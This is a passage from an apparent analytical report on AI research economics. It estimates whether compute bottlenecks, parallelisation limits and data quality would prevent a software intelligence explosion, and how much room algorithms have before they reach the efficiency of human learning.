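F = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour raises effort less and less, up to a ceiling. At σ = 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of each input.

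Suppose labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (γ = 0.5). With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 35-fold | none |
| 1 | 10-fold | none |
| 0.83 | 6.0-fold | 32-fold |
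| 0.7 | 3.7-fold | 5.0-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

The example assumes that the extra labour takes no compute away from experiments. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide it between these systems and their experiments.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year (although the periods they list add up to 25). A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose

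ln(K/L) = σ·ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher should rise threefold with σ = 0.5 and 380-fold with σ = 2.58. The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. By this estimate, researchers can easily replace compute.

In a second version, the input is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run:

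near-frontier experiments = x × experiment compute ÷ training compute

The factor x is larger if researchers can learn from smaller runs. It is 1,000 if results carry over from runs a thousandth of the frontier size. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

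The two versions give different results because the first uses the price of compute, which fell, and the second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. If a frontier run needs 1,000 times as many operations and each costs a tenth as much, the run costs 100 times as much. Over the decade, the laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first version, they were shifting spending toward an input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one input can easily replace another. In the second, the input was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

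The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1:3 in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second version cannot measure how laboratories responded when that number changed. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but partly because experiment compute on one side of the equation was calculated from training compute on the other.

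The ratio is doubtful. According to the spending figures in the first section, final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute budget in 2024, so everything else took about nine times as much. The two sources may separate research from training differently. A wrong ratio would not change the estimates of σ as long as the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

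Other inputs are rough too, since the staff numbers include people who do no research and some wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions, but they mention a point against the first. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely. Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, leaves the role of experiment compute to future research.

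### When progress on fixed hardware speeds itself up

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human researchers do. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. If this feedback is strong enough, it produces the software intelligence explosion mentioned in the previous section. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for one depends on σ:

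| σ | How research effort eventually grows | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | In proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | As A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ)·λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | It reaches a ceiling | φ > 1 |

With φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the left-hand sides are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so progress speeds itself up only if σ is above 1. The last condition, φ > 1, is especially hard to meet because it implies that a constant number of human researchers would already produce ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

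Forecasters often write the first condition as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ (1 − φ) is the return to research effort. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

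Those estimates come from years in which compute was growing. Forethought considers it possible that algorithms would improve only half as fast with constant training compute, because some methods help only in larger training runs. That would halve r to between 0.6 and 0.95, too low for an explosion in any of the three areas.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

In the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute restricts AI research less than low values of σ suggest. Those values come from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If that value applied to AI research, progress could reach only five or six times its present speed, however many researchers joined.

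Davidson doubts that such estimates apply. They usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automation could change it by orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one. Companies can also reorganise when labour becomes abundant, which raises σ over time, and automated researchers might manage this in weeks.

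He also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Compute and labour in the production function then both grow with A, so research effort does too, whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is again φ + λ > 1.

The usual reply is that useful experiments have to grow with the frontier. An efficiency gain raises the effective compute of experiments and of the frontier run equally, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. He also notes that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This second answer is weaker because the leading laboratories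 took a growing share of the world's chips, so their own capacity may have shrunk much less.

Davidson puts the most weight on the argument that compute would block an explosion only if it limited every route to improving AI. These routes include extrapolating from small experiments, designing better ones and building better software around existing models.

Published research gives some support to the idea that small experiments are enough. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. That much compute now costs about $90, by the cost formula in the first section.

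Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these produce mathematically identical results more efficiently, so their inventors did not need full training runs to check them. Some still needed many chips, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading training across a cluster, which required hardware equal to about 50 Nvidia H100s. Researchers could still have developed about half of all the innovations if they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s.

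The compute used for the other innovations rose 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year. The typical experiment therefore shrank by about half each year relative to the largest runs, which counts against the view that discoveries need near-frontier experiments. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and expects researchers to use compute more sparingly and look for methods that need less of it.

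But the catalogue leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. It also counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 2% or 90% of compute, and excludes methods that laboratories kept secret. Inventing a method may take little compute, while finding out which of a hundred methods works in a large run takes a lot. Earlier sections give examples of misleading small tests, such as tests of data filters that help small models but harm large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed for similar reasons.

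Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. For that range, the first table shows 100 times the labour giving 6 to 10 times the effort, so compute would matter little at first and much more later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance of a less extreme outcome, more than three years of AI progress at recent rates within one year. They give about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. These probabilities are judgments based on models with uncertain inputs.

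### Limits on parallel work

Even with plenty of compute, a million researchers may not be able to work on the same problem at once. The production function accounts for duplicated work through λ, but it still sets no upper limit on how fast progress can go as effort increases. With λ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in effort speeds up discovery 1,000-fold, and a further hundredfold increase speeds it up another tenfold.

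In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring more engineers, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. AI research has similar delays, because some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones and researchers have to learn from each other's results to avoid repeating work.

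Better tools can raise the limit, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts hold.
- If they improve faster than the algorithms but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting an explosion.

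Nobody has measured which case applies. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a METR experiment in which AI agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition described in the previous section. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained, and their returns fell much more slowly. This is limited evidence, because the agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, and newer models may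 do better.

Training time sets another limit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can head toward infinity at a finite date only if the time between AI generations rapidly approaches zero. Large training runs can take three months or more, which allows at most four full generations a year. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

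### Data for automated research

Experiments need data as well as chips, but researchers can reuse the same data, so running more experiments does not require more data. Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks therefore focuses less on the quantity of data than on two other problems.

One issue is data quality. Better data have so far come largely from human text and human experts. Once AI systems are better than those experts, they will have to create better examples themselves, which is harder. They already do some of this in reinforcement learning.

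The other is how well training data covers new methods. Today's models learn about the Transformer from millions of human-written articles and programs. If AI researchers invent a replacement, no such collection will exist for it, and models that need many examples to learn something may be worse at working with the replacement than they were with the Transformer.

Forethought argues that both problems would slow an explosion without stopping it, because they make every stage harder by roughly the same proportion. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% delay stretches them to 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. The argument depends on the delay staying proportional. If the second advance took twice as long as expected and the third four times as long, all three would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons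 to expect the proportion to stay constant but has no measurements.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. They assume that both grow 3-fold a year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the combined benchmark scale described in the section on measurement. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the third number is 6.5. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

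No one has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive in early 2026. In February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, the company's best model scored 16 points lower than its later model Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9%, per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration today but is getting stronger.

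This result could easily change with different inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the return to research rises to ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, which the 9% would exceed. If half of past progress depended on growing training runs, the return falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 31%. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

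The survey figure is also self-reported. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median of 130 research employees estimated that they produced four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company believes the true gain was somewhat lower. It also reports these figures:

| Anthropic's own measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Share of merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | over 80% |
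| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Speed-up of a small training program by Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3-fold |
| Speed-up of the same kind of program by Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52-fold |

Anthropic says the amount of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the last two tests, the goal and the measure of success were fixed in advance, and a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. None of these figures measures how much faster new algorithms are developed. If AI makes coding ten times faster but experiments take as long as before, a project that used to spend half its time on each finishes only 1.8 times as fast.

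AI systems that do research may be starting to compete with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the current one could still be small.

### Worked example: five years on fixed chips

The previous section included an example in which algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year, b was 1 and all compute stopped growing. In the next five years, they improved 7.3-fold instead of 525-fold. Now suppose AI systems multiply research labour by 100 at the start of the halt, without taking chips from experiments. If λ is 1, the total gain after t years is

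A = 1 + ln 3.5 × m × t

where m is the research effort from the first table. The last column converts each result into h, the share of software progress that depends on growing compute, with the formula h = 1 − ln(gain) ÷ ln 525.

| σ | Research effort (m) | Gain in five years | Implied h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 7.3-fold | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 24-fold | 0.49 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 39-fold | 0.42 |
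| 1 | 10 | 64-fold | 0.34 |
| 2.58 | 35 | about 220-fold | 0.14 |

A σ between 0.7 and 1 is a reasonable central assumption. A value near zero is unlikely because Barnett documents discoveries that needed little compute, and a value far above 1 is unlikely because methods need to be tested at scale, though the available data rule out neither. Duplicated work would reduce the benefit of extra labour. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the gain falls from 64-fold to 21-fold, and h rises to about one half.

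The table holds labour constant after the first jump. If better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, the difference between the rows becomes much larger. With λ = 1 again, the gain at σ = 0.7 could rise from 24-fold to at most 33-fold, because research effort is already close to its ceiling. At σ = 1, the gain would reach about 1,000-fold, twice the old trend, unless algorithms reached their own limit first.

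## Estimating how far current systems are from the limits of intelligence per unit of compute

In the previous section's last example, automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips could improve algorithms about 1,000-fold in five years. That is possible only if algorithms still have that much room to improve. Some limit must exist, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best. But no theorem gives the minimum compute for general intelligence, so forecasters estimate the remaining room mostly by comparing AI models with the human brain.

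The limit could apply to any of three kinds of efficiency:

- **Capability per FLOP of training.** Compute-equivalent gains measure this.
- **Capability per FLOP of use.** This determines what it costs to run a finished model.
- **Capability per example.** This is usually called sample efficiency, and it determines how much data a model needs.

A gain in one can come at the expense of another. A forecast of effective compute needs the room left in training efficiency.

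### How much compute human learning takes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as the brain, drawing on consultations with more than 30 experts. The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. For example, if 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) each pass on one signal a second, and modelling a signal takes 10 FLOP, then modelling the brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second. Carlsmith finds values from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He also scaled up the computation that artificial systems use to imitate parts of the brain, and he calculated an upper bound from the brain's energy budget and Landauer's limit.

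Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain at tasks, and he gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He does not assume that the brain performs anything like floating-point arithmetic. The minimum could be lower than his figures, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low numbers.

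If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a person who learns for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10^24 FLOP. By the cost formula in the first section, a training run of that size costs about $2 million. Counting only the first 18 years would reduce the total by less than half, a small change given that the brain's rate is uncertain by four orders of magnitude.

### Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude

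The Forethought note that an earlier section used for the limits of chips also estimates how much software could improve:

1. A human's learning takes 10^24 FLOP.
2. A future model takes 10^29 FLOP. Forethought called this hypothetical model GPT-6 and assumed that it would exceed GPT-4 by the same proportion as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.
3. If the model and the person are equally capable, the model's training is 10^5 times less efficient, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude.
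4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
5. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The second step does not match any known training run. The largest in Epoch AI's figures is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the human total. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* gets the same number for a hypothetical company that trains for three months on 300 megawatts of chips, or about 200,000 H100s. The calculation assumes that each chip has a peak of 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and runs at 40% utilization.

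| Model's training compute | Basis | Gap to human learning (OOMs) | Total with 4 to 10 added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^29 FLOP | Forethought's assumption | 5.0 | 9.0 to 15.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | Nesov's guess | 3.1 | 7.1 to 13.1 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 2.7 | 6.7 to 12.7 |

Using a real training run therefore lowers the midpoint from 12 to about 10. Carlsmith's range affects the estimate more than the choice of run does. If the brain needs only 10^13 FLOP per second, the gap between Grok 4 and human learning is 4.7 orders of magnitude, and if it needs 10^17, the gap is 0.7. If it needs 10^21, Grok 4's training was already 2,000 times as efficient as human learning.

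### Matching the capability of the model and the person

The lower numbers in the table also assume that the smaller runs produced models as capable as a person. If they did not, dividing their compute by 10^24 FLOP understates the gap. The full formula is

gap in OOMs = log10(m × training compute ÷ 10^24)

Here m is the factor by which developers using today's methods would have to multiply training compute to match a person. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the gap is 2.7 orders of magnitude if m is 1, 4.7 if m is 100, and 0.7 if m is 0.01. Forethought's figure of 5 orders of magnitude would still be right if today's methods needed 10^29 FLOP to match a person.

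The value of m depends on the task. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems still fail at complex, open-ended robot tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations. For robotics, m is therefore far above 1. For answering exam questions in many subjects, it is probably below 1, because some of a model's training compute goes toward learning far more fields than one person can master. A forecaster should choose a task first and then find the least compute anyone has used to match people on it, which may be much less than the largest training run used.

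The comparison also leaves out evolution, which produced the human brain only after an enormous number of earlier brains. This is reasonable for estimating how efficient a learner can be, since the compute for a model's final training run also excludes the experiments that produced its algorithm. But the brain's efficiency is therefore little evidence of how hard it would be to find an equally good algorithm.

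Leaving out evolution would be a mistake if people inherited much of their knowledge. Patel doubts this, because the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, which take little space to encode.

### Efficiency in use

A trained AI model may already use less compute than the human brain. A model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Nesov guesses that a leading 2026 model has 1.3 trillion active parameters, so each token would take about 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP. A comment on his essay cites an AI Futures Project figure of about 13 tokens per second for human thought. At that speed, the model would use 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP per second, about a thirtieth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

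But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. At 13 tokens per second, a person would think through about 70,000 tokens in that time. A model that used its whole allowance would use about 230 times as many, which would more than cancel a 30-fold advantage. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the allowance is a maximum and includes text that the model reads.

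### The sample efficiency gap

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour, while frontier models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a million-fold difference. That is near the top of the range his figures imply, since 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human amount and 200 trillion is a million times.

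A forecaster should not add this gap to the gap in training compute. Dividing compute by language tokens shows why:

- For a person, 10^24 FLOP ÷ (2 × 10^8 tokens) is 5 × 10^15 FLOP per token.
- For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, it is 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^13 FLOP per token.

On these figures, the brain uses 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per token of language as the model. The ratio is rough, because much of the brain's compute goes to vision, movement and other work. Still, the brain seems to need fewer examples than the model because it does more computation on each one.

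*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI developers would mostly have to make the same trade. One of its examples is EfficientZero V2, a system that learns a model of a video game and plans inside it. After about two hours of play on each of a set of Atari games, its average score was 2.4 times the human baseline, although it did badly at games that require long exploration. It needed so little play because it searched through imagined moves and repeatedly re-analysed old ones, which takes compute. In another example, researchers trained a language model to write new documents based on related ones. Adding these documents to the training data gave up to 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text, but writing them took extra compute.

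Some methods improve both kinds of efficiency. In a study that the essay describes, researchers first trained a model on 160 million tokens of simple artificial patterns, and it then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. According to the essay, such gains will probably become rarer as developers use up the easy ones.

### Objections to the million-fold figure

Children learn from far more than words. Patel puts all the sensory input of childhood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens would then have between 100 and 10,000 times as much data as a child. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that a child's sensory input may match or exceed a frontier model's dataset, which would leave no gap. But Patel and Steven Byrnes both note that people born blind, who miss most of this input, are just as intelligent. Byrnes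 adds, in the discussion of the essay, that a fair comparison would also have to count the images that models learn from.

Part of people's advantage in learning new tasks may also come from what they already know. The essay describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies. People took over 20 minutes to finish the altered game, compared with under 2 for the original. Patel replies that models remain slow to learn even after a broad education. A trained programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but AI developers still have to collect large amounts of expert data for each new skill.

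Brain size could be another explanation, because larger models learn more from each example. The brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, while Patel puts current frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an estimate of how much size could help. When a developer has balanced parameters and data, the parameter term of the error is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It would then need less data by a factor of

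1.82^(1/0.28) = 8.5

Patel gives this factor as about 10, which would reduce a 50,000-fold gap only to about 6,000-fold. The calculation is sound if the scaling law holds, but researchers fitted that law to models far smaller than the brain and assumed that parameters and data contribute to the error separately.

Both sides agree that developers could make better use of their data. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may generate a long chain of reasoning and learn only whether the result was right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that the longest chains provide less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Because generating each token takes compute, a method that extracted more information from each chain would reduce the compute needed as well as the number of examples.

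Byrnes and the essay disagree about whether known methods could reach human sample efficiency, and nobody has run the test that either describes. Byrnes says in the discussion that no existing algorithm could learn from 18 years of varied experience and then master driving in 30 hours. The essay gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving.

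### Ceilings that researchers know

Although nobody can calculate the limit for intelligence as a whole, several parts of an AI system have known or measured limits.

Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that utilization cannot exceed 100% and that a number takes at least one bit. A developer at 40% utilization can therefore gain at most 2.5-fold by raising it. If every halving of precision doubled a chip's speed, going from 8 bits to 1 would gain another 8-fold. The combined 20-fold gain, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, counts toward physical compute rather than the efficiency multiplier. The real gain would be smaller, because a model with one-bit numbers would probably need more parameters. Byrnes guesses that all optimizations for a fixed hardware and training setup might give 20-fold over a hasty first version, but only about 3-fold over one that engineers have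 worked on for many months.

The error floor in scaling laws does not set a minimum for the compute needed to reach a given error above it, so it does not limit compute-equivalent gains. It also does not limit capability, since models can become more capable without a lower loss.

The amount of knowledge a model can store also seems limited. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. At that capacity, a model would need at least 500 billion parameters to hold 10^12 bits of facts. This limit has been measured, not proven, and it concerns memorised facts, not reasoning. Developers can get around it by letting a model look facts up or by using a mixture of experts.

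For some classical problems, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do much better than the known ones. Sherry and Thompson (2021) trace the history of many such algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* One example is sorting a list by comparing pairs of items. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison at best halves the number of possibilities, so sorting takes at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 19.0 million, so a better algorithm could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by less than 3%.

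Mathematicians can prove a limit on the efficiency of sorting algorithms because sorting has an exact definition. Learning to be generally capable has no exact definition, and a developer can change the data, the training goal or the model as long as the result is useful. The proofs for classical algorithms show that progress can end, but they are not evidence that machine learning is close to that point.

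### Two views of the remaining room

The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude in Forethought's fourth step come from Davidson and Houlden. They listed ways in which an ideal learner could do better than a human one, asked people with relevant knowledge to guess the size of each, and had others review the results. Better data quality, for example, might make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient, and fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might make it 3 to 30 times more efficient. They also count differences between people, the small share of life that people spend on focused study, and the brain being severely undertrained, with very little experience for its size. A smaller brain with more experience could reach the same ability with less compute. The brain's large size may thus help it learn from few examples but make it use more compute.

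Adding up the low ends of these guesses gave 4 orders of magnitude, and adding up the high ends gave 12. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because some items might overlap. Adding the extremes overstates the range if the guesses are independent. With four items that are each uncertain by 1 order of magnitude, the total would be uncertain by about 2 orders of magnitude, rather than the 4 that adding the extremes gives. But the guesses probably share errors, because they come from the same small group of people and nobody could check them against data.

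A critic asked why better algorithms could not save 3 million-fold rather than 3- to 30-fold. Davidson conceded that this item was "especially ungrounded" and that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their model. The estimate gives reasons to expect some room above human efficiency, but its upper end has little support. Epoch AI's internal poll, mentioned in the first section, had a median of 5 orders of magnitude. That median is also based on guesses, but it suggests that 10 is a high central estimate.

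Byrnes describes a view that predicts much less room for improvement in the near term. On this view, people who apply machine learning to a task soon get close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware. The opposing view is that thousands of person-years of research can keep finding improvements worth orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first view, because he estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved only 10-fold since 2018. He does not consider this strong evidence.

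The NanoGPT speedrun tests this claim fairly directly, because its rules fix the text and the chips. Its 30-fold gain since GPT-2 suggests that developers in 2019 were well short of the best possible efficiency. The gain is only 1.5 orders of magnitude, though, and some of the methods may not work in large models. The result contradicts a strict version of the view Byrnes favours, but it does not show that 10 orders of magnitude of improvement remain.

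Byrnes and Davidson also disagree less than they seem to, because Byrnes makes an exception for new paradigms and expects one. The essay on sample efficiency reports his guess that a single consumer graphics card could eventually train and run a human-level AI system. If such a card performs 10^14 FLOP per second and training takes three years, the total is about 10^22 FLOP, which matches the low end of Carlsmith's range for human learning. Both can therefore expect large total gains, but they disagree about how those gains will arrive. If Byrnes is right, refining today's language models will soon stop producing large improvements, and further progress will depend on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

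### Why returns could fall before the limit

Progress can slow long before an algorithm reaches its limit, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. The production function in the previous section has no ceiling, so it cannot describe this slowdown if its exponents stay constant. Davidson thinks that even if the return to research effort, r, starts above 1, it has a good chance of falling below 1 within 10 orders of magnitude of progress. Ten orders of magnitude is more than many technologies have improved in total, and is comparable to the improvement in computing hardware over its history.

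A simple way to include the slowdown is to let each year's gain shrink in proportion to the room that is left:

progress in OOMs after t years = R × (1 − e^(−g × t ÷ R))

R is the total room for improvement and g is the initial yearly gain, both in orders of magnitude. If the initial gain is 3-fold per year, g is 0.48.

| Room for improvement | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
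| No limit | 243-fold | 3.5 billion-fold |
| 10 OOMs | 130-fold | 1.4 million-fold |
| 5 OOMs | 79-fold | 18,000-fold |
| 2 OOMs | 25-fold | 96-fold |

The proportional decline is an assumption, and progress could instead stay fast until shortly before the limit. If the decline is proportional, assuming that 10 orders of magnitude of improvement remain instead of 5 changes a five-year forecast by less than a factor of two, but a 20-year forecast by a factor of almost 80. The difference would matter much sooner in a software intelligence explosion. The 1,000-fold gain over five years in the previous section's example is 3 orders of magnitude, which is less than a third of the total if 10 remain and impossible if only 2 do.
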